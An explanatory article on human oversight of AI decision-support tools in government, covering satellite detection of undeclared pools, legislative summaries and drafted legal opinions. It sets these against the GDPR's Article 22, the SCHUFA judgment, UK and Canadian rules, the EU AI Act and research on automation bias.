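# Human oversight of AI decision support in public administration: satellite inspection, legislative tracking and legal opinions

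## How AI systems flag, summarise and draft for officials

Public administrations have used computers for decades to store files and calculate sums owed. More recently they have added systems whose output is closer to a judgement. These systems flag gardens that seem to contain undeclared pools, identify bills that concern a particular ministry, or draft possible answers to legal questions. They are called decision support systems, and their output goes to an official, who formally decides.

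The output may be a flag, which signals that a case may be a breach and that somebody should look at it. It may also be a summary of a text that the reader doesn't have time to read in full, or a draft that an official can sign. In each case, governments name human review as the safeguard, meaning that an official examines the output before it takes effect and has the power to change or reject it. How much that official can find out depends heavily on what the system has already done.

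Such systems are now common. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which draws on a 2025 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that 35 of the 36 member countries that took part use AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States did not take part. Thirty-one countries (86%) use AI for internal processes, up from 23 of 33 in 2023, but only 13 (36%) use it for policymaking. Fifteen (42%) use generative AI, the kind that writes text, to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 use it to help write policy documents. A single project is enough for a country to count as a user, and the answers describe 2023 and 2024, so the figures show how far the practice had spread by then but give little indication of how much work is done with AI today.

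ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, of whom only 18% thought that their governments used AI effectively. Google sponsored the survey, so its headline figure is best treated as a rough indication. Few governments can say whether the tools help. Only ten of the 36 countries told the OECD that they measure any effect of their AI projects.

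### From an aerial image to a letter

In France, a pool raises the property tax on a house. *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, by the tax authority (DGFiP), and a 2024 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, both describe what happens when an owner never reports a pool to the tax office.

The national mapping institute photographs the country from the air. Software then assigns every pixel to a class, such as building, bare ground or water, largely by its colour. This is a form of image classification, which means sorting pictures or parts of pictures into a fixed list of categories. The software has learned the categories from examples and chooses the one whose examples match best, so it may classify a blue tarpaulin of the right size as water. A further step joins neighbouring water pixels into an outline with map coordinates.

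A program then compares the outline with the land register plan and with the tax office's papers, including building permits and owners' declarations. It drops outlines that have a matching declaration and flags the rest.

The first person to see the case is an official, who opens the flag in a viewer that lays the outline over the photograph and checks it before anyone contacts the owner. If the official confirms the anomaly, the tax office writes to the owner and asks for a declaration, which the owner can make online or on paper, as Echo du Mardi's *Les impôts préviennent les propriétaires gardois de piscines non déclarées* (2023) explained to readers in the south of France.

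Before an official first looks, the system has already determined which properties appear. It leaves out pools hidden under trees and pools it has wrongly matched to a neighbour's declaration. It has also determined which facts the official sees, which are an outline, a photograph and the state of the register. According to the Sénat, the mapping institute renews its photographs for a third of the French *départements* each year, so the one on screen may be almost three years old. The wording of the letter matters little here, since it only asks the owner to correct the record.

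Other tax offices work in a similar way. According to the OECD's *Tax administration*, Greece looks for undeclared pools in satellite images. Martin (2026) reported in October, in *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s’attaque à deux autres constructions*, that France has moved on to verandas and garden sheds.

### False alarms, missed cases and the base rate

Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag on a case where nothing is wrong, such as a pool that the owner declared but the register shows in the wrong place. A missed case is a real breach that the system does not flag. Making the software more sensitive reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, and making it less sensitive does the opposite.

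The official reviewing the flags mostly cares about precision, the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the software and just as much on the base rate, the share of all cases in which there is something to find.

According to the Sénat, France has 3 million in-ground pools, of which about 150,000, or 5%, might have been taxable but untaxed. With that 5% as the base rate, suppose for illustration that a system catches 90% of the undeclared pools and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

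- Of the 150,000 undeclared pools, it flags 135,000 and misses 15,000.
- Of the 2,850,000 pools in good order, it flags 142,500.
- The officials receive 277,500 flags, of which 135,000 are correct. Precision is 49%.

This hypothetical system classifies nearly 95% of all pools correctly, but slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. If undeclared pools were ten times rarer, at 0.5%, the same software would produce 13,500 correct flags and 149,250 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 8%.

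Percentages in press releases and parliamentary reports need careful reading for the same reason. The Sénat also describes a French customs project that uses AI to find drugs in X-ray images of parcels, and gives its "précision" in early tests as about 80%. In the strict sense of the word, about four out of five flagged parcels contained drugs. But "précision" can also mean accuracy in general, and the Sénat gives no parcel counts that would show which meaning applies. If the test images contained a far higher share of drug parcels than ordinary post does, the figure would be lower in a real sorting centre.

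Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because officials eventually review every case the system flags, but nobody reviews the rest. The only way to estimate how many cases were missed is to inspect some that the system did not flag.

Correct flags also take staff time, and a long queue leaves less time for each. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, examined 35 AI systems in the finance ministry in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024). It warned that such tools can add to the workload, either because they detect more irregularities that staff must process or because they produce wrong answers that staff must correct. On customs, the Sénat says that if a technology detected a hundred times more trafficking, the administration would not have the means to deal with it under present rules.

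### From a bill to a minister's briefing

Tracking legislation means working with text, and the first problem is finding the right text. Suppose a member of parliament introduces a bill on rented flats, and an official in the housing ministry needs to know about it by the next morning.

A program collects the day's parliamentary documents and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the official's query, then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. A search for "housing" can therefore find a bill about "dwellings", which a plain word search would miss. *Parlex*, a research tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), combines this kind of search with a daily email on topics the user has chosen.

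The official opens the alert and asks for a summary, which a language model writes. A language model is an AI system that produces text a fragment at a time, predicting likely continuations from patterns in the very large body of text it was trained on. Because that text doesn't include a bill tabled yesterday, the program first searches for passages that seem relevant and passes them to the model along with the request. The model then writes a summary that cites them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model current material and gives the reader sources to check. However, if the search ranks a clause too low, the summary will omit it without any sign that it is missing.

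The official then edits the summary into a briefing, and the minister reads the briefing.

In this chain, the official first learns of the bill from the alert, after the system has classified it as concerning housing. If the search had filed it under another subject, the official might have heard of it from a journalist instead. By the time the summary arrives, the system has also selected the main provisions and worded their description. The minister sees what is left after the search, the model and the official have each made a selection.

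The handling of amendments shows why governments want these tools. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes how French ministries must send every proposed change to a bill to the right department, look for similar past amendments, summarise it, and prepare the notes from which ministers speak in the chamber. The finance bill for 2024 drew about 5,400 amendments. A fairly simple tool based on key terms assigned 94% of them to a department in under ten minutes, leaving some 320 for people to place. The 94% counts all automatic assignments, whether or not they were correct. A second tool, which compares wording, found an existing counterpart for about a sixth of the amendments, so staff could reuse earlier notes. Reusing notes saves work and keeps the government's answers consistent, but it can also repeat old mistakes. The team used the language model only for the summaries,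 which simple matching could not produce.

### From a request for advice to a signature

A legal opinion is a government lawyer's written advice on whether an act is lawful. It may or may not bind the official who asked for it. For example, a ministry that wants to extend a cleaning contract without a new tender might ask its lawyers whether that would be lawful.

Someone loads the request and the file into the system. A search retrieves statutes, judgments and perhaps earlier opinions on similar contracts. The language model then drafts an opinion that sets out the facts, the law and a conclusion, often following the office's own template, so that it looks like the office's earlier opinions. The lawyer reads the draft, makes any necessary changes and signs it.

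Parts of this chain already appear in official plans. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) includes two designs from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. One distributes members' requests for bills or research among groups of experts. The other finds the documents most relevant to a request and shows them to the expert who will handle it. For government lawyers, a conference programme from the AGU, Brazil's federal attorneys' office, lists AI functions in the office's Super Sapiens system that accept several files at once and offer a choice of models and a bank of ready-made instructions.

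Office routine, more than the software, determines whether the lawyer sees the matter before the system drafts an opinion. A lawyer who reads the request and the file first can form a view of the question and check the draft against it. If the system runs first, the lawyer sees the question and a proposed answer together. The draft already contains a framing of the problem, a selection of authorities and facts from the file, and proposed wording, including the conclusion, so it gives the lawyer far more than a satellite inspection system gives an inspector by marking an outline on a photograph.

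A language model may also hallucinate, which means that it presents a false statement or an invented source as fact. This happens because the model generates text by predicting likely continuations. After the words "as the court held in", it is likely to produce a case name and a number, even if no such judgment exists. Retrieval lowers this risk by giving the model real texts to work from, but the model can still cite a genuine judgment for a rule that the judgment does not contain.

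Brazilian public bodies set different limits on the use of AI. Under Prefeitura de Porto Alegre's *Guia de boas práticas*, written for public lawyers, AI may help but does not replace the lawyer's technical and legal work. The generative AI guide from the ESMPU, the training school of Brazil's federal prosecution service, is stricter and recommends avoiding opinions, speeches and decisions based on AI.

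### What the reviewer has to compare

A flag is the easiest of these outputs to check because the evidence fits on one screen. The official compares the outline with the photograph and can often see at once that the supposed pool is a tarpaulin. The comparison may confirm that there is a pool, but whether the owner owes tax on it can depend on facts that no aerial picture shows, which is one reason to write to the owner before sending a bill.

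To check a summary, a reviewer needs the whole text. The links that a tool such as Parlex provides let the reader check whether a cited passage supports a sentence, but they don't reveal what the summary has left out. DSIT acknowledges that Parlex's search may miss relevant content and that its summaries may omit crucial context, and it makes users responsible for verifying what they find. That advice is sound but awkward, since people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original. Gesnouin and colleagues say that readers need to be able to discuss an amendment without going back to the full text. Anyone can read a single amendment of about two pages, but the 5,400 amendments to the finance bill come to nearly 11,000 pages.

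A lawyer reviewing a draft opinion must check that each source exists, is still in force and supports the sentence that cites it. The lawyer must also compare the facts in the draft with those in the file, including inconvenient ones that the draft may have left out. The search may also have missed a judgment that points the other way. Rereading the draft will not reveal it, so the lawyer has to know of it already or look for it, and by then is doing much of the work of writing the opinion.

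## When a recommendation amounts to a decision

In administrative law, a decision is an act that changes someone's legal position, such as a tax bill or a permit refusal. Data protection law also treats acts with a similarly serious effect on a person as decisions. A preparatory step, such as fetching a file, leads towards a decision but settles nothing by itself. A recommendation is a preparatory step that proposes an outcome, which the official is free to reject. In the French search for undeclared pools, taking the aerial photograph is a preparatory step, flagging a pool is a recommendation to pursue its owner, and the tax bill that may follow is the decision.

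The line between a recommendation and a decision matters because most legal safeguards apply only to decisions. An owner can appeal against the bill but usually not against the flag that prompted it. European data protection law reserves its strictest rules for decisions that a machine makes alone. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology office and a law firm, therefore treats human review both as a duty in its own right and as something that helps to determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated".

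Public bodies therefore have a reason to put an official at the end of the process even if that official never changes anything. But LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that wider data protection law and other public-sector rules often still require human review and transparency.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It requires that there be a decision, that the decision rest solely on automated processing, and that it have legal effects for the person concerned or affect them in a similarly significant way.

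The article is worded as a right, but it applies even if nobody invokes it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the people it affects. Public bodies will mostly rely on the third exception. The law must give people at least the right to have a human step in, to state their view and to challenge the result. One of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions.

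The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court had to decide what the word covers in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

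The Court found that the score could itself be the decision. It reasoned in three steps, one for each condition:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, if that result affects a person significantly.
2. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as somebody's reliability or economic situation.
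3. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a determining role, even though a bank formally refused.

The Court also worried that if the score were only a preparatory act, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give her one, because it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates a score.

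After this judgment, an organisation cannot show that its system only advises by pointing to who signs. The test is how strongly the signatory draws on the output, but the judgment sets no threshold, and its only measure is "almost all cases". The judgment also concerns two separate organisations, and the CJEU tied the gap in protection to that arrangement. A tax office that runs its own software holds both the flag and the explanation, so it could argue that the reasoning does not apply to it. An owner could answer that the Court's broad reading of "decision" rests on the wording of Article 22, which is the same regardless of how many organisations are involved.

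### Meaningful involvement in the UK, impact in Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement", a test that has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. On any natural reading, an official who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it would not be meaningfully involved.

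The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may, with Parliament's approval, issue regulations listing kinds of cases that do or do not involve a human meaningfully. Ministers could use these regulations to give officials a clear standard, but they could also declare a very light check sufficient.

The new UK rules are also softer in that they generally permit solely automated decisions and require safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits such decisions with exceptions. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining restrictions concern sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An official's involvement therefore determines whether people in the UK get these safeguards, and much less often whether the authority may use the system at all.

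The same section of the Act sets a different test for the intelligence services, which omits the word "meaningful". For them, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. So a decision would fall outside the rule if an officer could have stepped in, even if the officer never looked at the case.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 for federal departments, covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by calling its tool advisory. The directive applies only to administrative decisions that affect somebody's rights, privileges or interests. Departments rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. The system may decide without an official's direct involvement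 at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

### How the EU AI Act classes systems

Unlike Article 22, the EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by their intended use, before anyone has used them to make a particular decision. Among the systems that remain legal, those it classes as high-risk are subject to the strictest requirements, including human oversight under its Article 14.

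*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Either it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU product safety laws, or its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the criteria do not include whether a system's design makes people especially likely to accept its output without checking. Two flagging tools with identical screens can therefore fall into different classes because one is used for asylum claims and the other for garden pools.

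Article 6(3) then releases some of the systems in Annex III. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. That exception is open to a system intended for any of four purposes:

- to perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
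- to improve the result of work that a human has already completed, for instance by polishing the language;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- to perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it) is the first to judge whether the exception applies, and must document its judgement.

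The meaning of "preparatory" is an obvious subject for dispute. A search tool that finds a file on request is easy to classify as preparatory. A tool that ranks files by suspicion also runs before the assessment, but an official with time for only fifty of five hundred files will open the ones at the top. The provider can argue that the tool only prepares the work, while a person whose file it ranked third can argue that it materially influenced the outcome, much as OQ's score did.

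Annex III lists several uses by law enforcement, but under a recital, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count among them. Annex III also covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete case. Under another recital, this does not include purely ancillary work, such as removing names from judgments, and the final decision must remain with a human.

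None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018.

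### A flag, a summary and a draft opinion

The French pool flag, as the tax authority describes its use, probably falls outside Article 22, since an official checks it and the letter that follows only asks for a declaration. If the office let the software issue bills by itself, that would be a solely automated decision with legal effects, and the office would need a law that authorised it.

Most of the difficult cases fall between these two arrangements. Suppose an official confirms several hundred flags a day and each confirmation leads to a bill, so that on paper a human decides every case. An owner could try to show under the SCHUFA test that the flag determines the outcome in almost every case, and under the UK test that nobody could be meaningfully involved at that pace.

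With farm payments, an automated flag can amount to a decision sooner, before any official has reviewed it. Much of this support in the EU depends on the area a farmer declares, and paying agencies use satellite images to check the claims. If a flag on a field automatically holds back the money until an official looks at the case, and that takes four months, the farmer has lost income for a season without any human having decided anything. The hold itself may well count as a decision under Article 22, whatever the official later concludes. However, the article protects only human beings, so a farm run as a company could not rely on it.

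The pool tool is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III has no entry for taxation, and the recital excludes administrative tax proceedings from law enforcement. The classification is less clear if the office also uses the flags to open criminal fraud investigations, because the recital covers only systems "specifically intended" for administrative work.

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The recitals give examples such as health care, social security and housing, which suggests that farm payments are not covered, although a smallholder who lives on them might well consider them essential.

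If a flagging tool did fall under Annex III, it could qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks only if it did not profile people. Software that compares the outline of a field with a map describes only land, but if it also uses a farmer's past claims to estimate how likely that farmer is to cheat, it is profiling the farmer and the exception no longer applies.

Legislative summaries are the easiest to classify. A summary of a housing bill makes no decision about an individual, so Article 22, the UK rules and Canada's directive do not apply. Annex III lists systems intended to influence elections or how people vote in them, but an internal briefing is not one. Yet if the search misses a bill, the ministry may lose its chance to object, and the consequences may reach far more people than a single tax demand does. None of these rules lets an individual complain about that omission.

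Whether Annex III covers a tool for drafting legal opinions depends largely on who uses it. A government lawyer who advises a ministry is not a judicial authority, so the entry on the administration of justice doesn't cover the lawyer's drafting tool. It would cover the same software if the provider intended it for judges, even though the software would search the same judgments and apply law to facts in the same way. Coverage is less clear when a legal office also settles disputes, because Annex III includes systems that serve a similar purpose in alternative dispute resolution.

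Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the legal opinion concerns an individual. For example, a ministry might seek an opinion on whether it may dismiss an employee. A lawyer signs the AI's draft without reading it, and the head of personnel follows it, as that office nearly always follows legal advice. The head of personnel may have considered the case carefully without knowing that no human had done the legal analysis. The employee could argue from SCHUFA that the draft was the real decision. The ministry would answer that two people were involved between the draft and the dismissal. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act specifies whose involvement counts when several officials handle a case in turn.

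### Whether the line can hold

Ruschemeier and Hondrich, in *Automation bias in public administration*, argue that the law's division between "fully automated" and "human" decisions is untenable. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, make the case in a shorter form. Set out premise by premise, it runs as follows:

1. EU law practically prohibits fully automated decisions and regulates decision support much more lightly.
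2. That difference is justified only if the human who receives the output really checks it.
3. Decades of research show that people are poor at passive monitoring and have trouble judging how far to rely on a system. One result is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking.
4. Supported decisions therefore carry risks comparable to those of automated ones, for individual legal protection, equal treatment and the administration's duty to act lawfully.
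5. Comparable risks call for comparable protection.

They conclude that the present distinction is "not convincing". They don't want to ban decision support, but they ask for systems whose output officials can verify. They suggest several levels of review, assessments before a system goes into use, staff rotation, making it easier for the people affected to prove their case, or requirements modelled on Article 22.

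Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) wrote in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, because officials may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp a proposal. *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023) adds that one support system feeds a very large number of decisions, so an error can affect many more people.

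The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from England in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2017, police in Durham used a program called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Where reliance is that heavy, the EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and says explicitly that it is not interpreting the law.

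The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the easiest to challenge. Research shows that people check badly, but their checks can still help. If officials catch even one wrong flag in five, the owners concerned are better off than under full automation. The argument gives good grounds for regulating decision support more closely than EU law does now, but weaker grounds for treating the two kinds of decision alike.

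A defender of the present law can also reply that a legal rule has to be workable. An authority must know which rules apply before it buys a system, and a court must be able to tell afterwards whether the authority followed them. The file usually shows whether a human took part, but it is much harder to establish whether that human thought independently. Laux and Ruschemeier's own findings support this reply. They find that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, that re-enacting a review as an experiment is likely to cost too much, and that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine evidence such as the time stamps on decisions. If the rule covered every machine influence, Article 22's prohibition could also apply to ordinary office work done with search engines and spreadsheets.

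The same defender could add that other law already protects people affected by supported decisions. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli and colleagues name two long-standing rules of administrative law. Officials with a power to judge individual cases may not commit in advance to following a program's output, and they may not delegate their judgement to the company that wrote the program. It is uncertain how much these rules help in practice. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* observes that the courts had not yet applied such principles to automation bias.

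The reply gives good reasons for drawing a line, but it doesn't show that the line must separate decisions with a human from decisions without one. FernUniversität Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, the page of the research project on which Ruschemeier and Hondrich worked, states that Article 22 "explicitly does not cover decision-support systems". That has been too simple since SCHUFA, where the Court applied the article to a credit score even though the score supports a bank's decision. The Court's test was the weight of the output, while the test is the quality of the human involvement under the UK Act and the impact on the person under Canada's directive. Canada's test is the easiest to apply in advance, since a department can estimate a system's impact before any official has used it.

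The European and British tests depend on what officials do with the system's output, and an authority can record this. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. A low rate is ambiguous, since the system may be right most of the time, but without any figure an authority has little to show a court except its own description of the procedure. The GDPR requires the organisation that controls the data to be able to demonstrate that it processes them lawfully, as the CJEU reiterated in the SCHUFA judgment.

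## What counts as real human review

A signature alone does not satisfy the British or the European test for automated decisions. In human review, an official examines the system's output before signing, whereas rubber-stamping means approving it without examining the matter. The two can look identical in a file because both leave the same signature under the same recommendation.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention by the person's competence and authority to change the output. This is a sound start, but an experienced inspector with full powers could meet both criteria and still click "confirm" on every case. Case law adds little to this definition. When the Dutch data protection authority (AP) prepared its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), it had only some court decisions to draw on, and also relied on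 guidelines, research and its staff's experience.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Human oversight is a broader term than human review. The EDPS uses it to mean the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. An authority can arrange this in several ways, and the French search for undeclared pools shows how they differ.

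If officials approve each case, the tax office sends no letter until someone has looked at the flag. Only this arrangement is human review in the strict sense, because someone examines each flag before it has any effect.

The office could instead let the software send the letters while an official monitored the run, with the power to stop it. The official might notice that the software had raised four hundred flags in one village overnight and halt the batch, but would not look at most individual cases. Monitoring can catch faults that show up as a pattern, but it does little for a single owner whose pool is registered in the wrong garden.

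In an audit, somebody checks afterwards whether the letters sent last quarter, for example, were justified. This can uncover errors that nobody noticed at the time, and the office can then correct the software, but the owners already have their letters. If the auditor looks only at a sample, errors in the other cases may stay hidden.

Approval, monitoring and auditing can all take place without real review. An official who approves an outline without comparing it with the photograph has not reviewed it. Monitoring is no better if the person at the screen cannot stop the run or doesn't know what a normal day looks like. An auditor who checks only that every file contains a signature has not examined the decisions. In each case, it helps to ask whether the person would have had a realistic chance of noticing a wrong output and doing something about it.

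A right to ask for human intervention after a decision is different again, because the review starts only when the person affected complains. It therefore depends on that person knowing about the right and having the time to use it.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't bind the pool search or a tool that summarises bills. It is still the most detailed account in EU law of what an overseer needs. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which must deliver a system that people can oversee. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, summarises the main ones. The article has five paragraphs:

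1. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. The aim of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could foresee.
3. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.
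4. The system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, set out below.
5. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The fourth paragraph comes closest to describing a review. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For pool flags, that would include knowing that the software confuses tarpaulins with water. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker, and to interpret the output correctly. For a suspicion score, that means knowing whether "80" is a probability or only a rank. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse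 its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The paragraph requires providers only to "enable" oversight, so a provider can comply by supplying clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button, even if no official ever presses the button. Article 26 fills part of this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article explicitly covers time for review or what happens to an official who disagrees with the system too often. An authority could interpret "support" as including both, but it could also interpret it as access to a help desk.

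### Five conditions, removed one at a time

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a technical means of intervening, access to the information needed to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risks to the people affected. The EDPS adds organisational requirements, including sufficient time, training, and no fear of consequences for an override.

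Of the conditions listed in the AI Act and by the EDPS, the reviewer's intentions are the hardest to test because nobody can inspect them, but an auditor can inspect what the workplace rewards instead. The lists then reduce to five conditions that someone outside the office could check: competence, authority to refuse, time, access to evidence that the system did not select, and no penalty for disagreeing.

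A hypothetical farmer claims subsidies for ten hectares of grassland, and software that reads satellite images flags two of them as scrub. The official reviewing the flag can read such images and has the authority to clear the flag herself. She has fifteen minutes, and she can open older images and the farmer's own photographs. Her managers care whether her conclusions are correct, whether she upholds the flag or clears it. We can see what each of these five conditions contributes by removing it and keeping the other four.

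Even with time and evidence, a reviewer without competence cannot tell grazed land with a few bushes from abandoned land, so her corrections are about as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. The agency can test reviewers' competence with cases whose answers it already knows. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias.

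Suppose instead that she is competent but can only add a comment, and the payment stays on hold until a regional manager lifts the flag. She is then an adviser, and the manager's review is the one that counts. Something similar happened in England in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An auditor can usually settle this point from the records by looking for a rejection that took effect and checking who else had to agree.

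An official who has 400 flags to clear in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. Whether that is enough depends on what she has to decide. The EDPS contrasts checking that a picture shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether it shows an offence. Similarly, the official can see in a few seconds that there are bushes in a field, but not whether they make the land ineligible. The agency could have an experienced colleague review some cases properly, time the work, and compare the result with the time the daily quota allows.

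The loss of independent evidence is the easiest problem to overlook because the review still looks thorough. An inspector who sees only one satellite image, the software's outline and the word "scrub" can check that the outline fits the image. But if the satellite passed over before the farmer cleared the bushes, she will confirm a false alarm even after fifteen minutes of careful checking. An explanation from the system doesn't solve this because it draws on the same data. Checking a summary of a bill without the full text has the same weakness. The EDPS's condition that operators have the relevant information doesn't specify who selects it.

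Finally, suppose that clearing a flag takes two paragraphs of reasons and counts against her team's target, while confirming it takes one click. She will probably still clear the obvious mistakes, but she will be tempted to confirm the doubtful ones. DLA Piper observes that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing, and that in high-volume work this can mean a support tool effectively makes the decisions. The EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, as an extreme case. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. An authority that wants reasons for overrides can remove the imbalance by asking for a sentence of reasons for approvals too.

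None of the five can replace another, and even all five together don't guarantee that the official pays attention. They also don't justify using a bad system. In a checklist whose controls cover recommendations as well as decisions, the EDPS (2026) treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of defective design, and advises against putting such a system into production until the risks are dealt with.

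### How workplaces shape oversight: the Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. Caseworkers supervised it and could change the category. Part of the data came from an interview conducted at the computer. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the questions sounded open, but the caseworker had to choose from fixed answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work.

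*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) used this system to study what enables frontline welfare staff to oversee an algorithm. Earlier research had focused on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on machines. This study combined quantitative and qualitative methods and identified four other kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

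The EDPS's separate account of the same job centres gives examples of such influences. Caseworkers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system. The system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

When a caseworker accepts a wrong category because her manager has banned changes, the cause is the ban rather than automation bias, and she may know the category is wrong. A course on over-reliance would not help her, but withdrawing the ban might. Spatola (2026) similarly argues in an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, that relying on a system can be rational when time is scarce, staff have productivity targets and superiors endorse the system. Evidence from one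 algorithm in one country cannot show how common this is, but a high rate of agreement with a system may have causes that testing individual reviewers would not reveal.

### Who has to counter automation bias

The Polish case is also relevant to a dispute about the AI Act. Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, but it places the duty on the provider, who must deliver the system in a form that lets overseers stay aware of this bias. The authority that deploys the system has the more general duties of Article 26.

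In their 2025 study of automation bias in the Act, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers deals inadequately with two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. They also question whether the Act should have targeted awareness of the bias rather than regulating the risk directly. Since the Act is now law, they propose more modestly that the harmonised standards (technical specifications that providers can follow to show that they comply) should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI.

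A provider can make the override button as prominent as the approve button and show the evidence before the recommendation, but it never meets the officials who use its system. It cannot set the daily quota in a tax office in Lyon or stop a manager in Poland from forbidding changes to the system's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, the deployer remains responsible for who reviews, how much time they have, how they are trained, how the organisation measures productivity and how it handles disagreement. An on-screen warning might have met the awareness requirement in the Polish job centres without leading officials to change any of the assigned categories.

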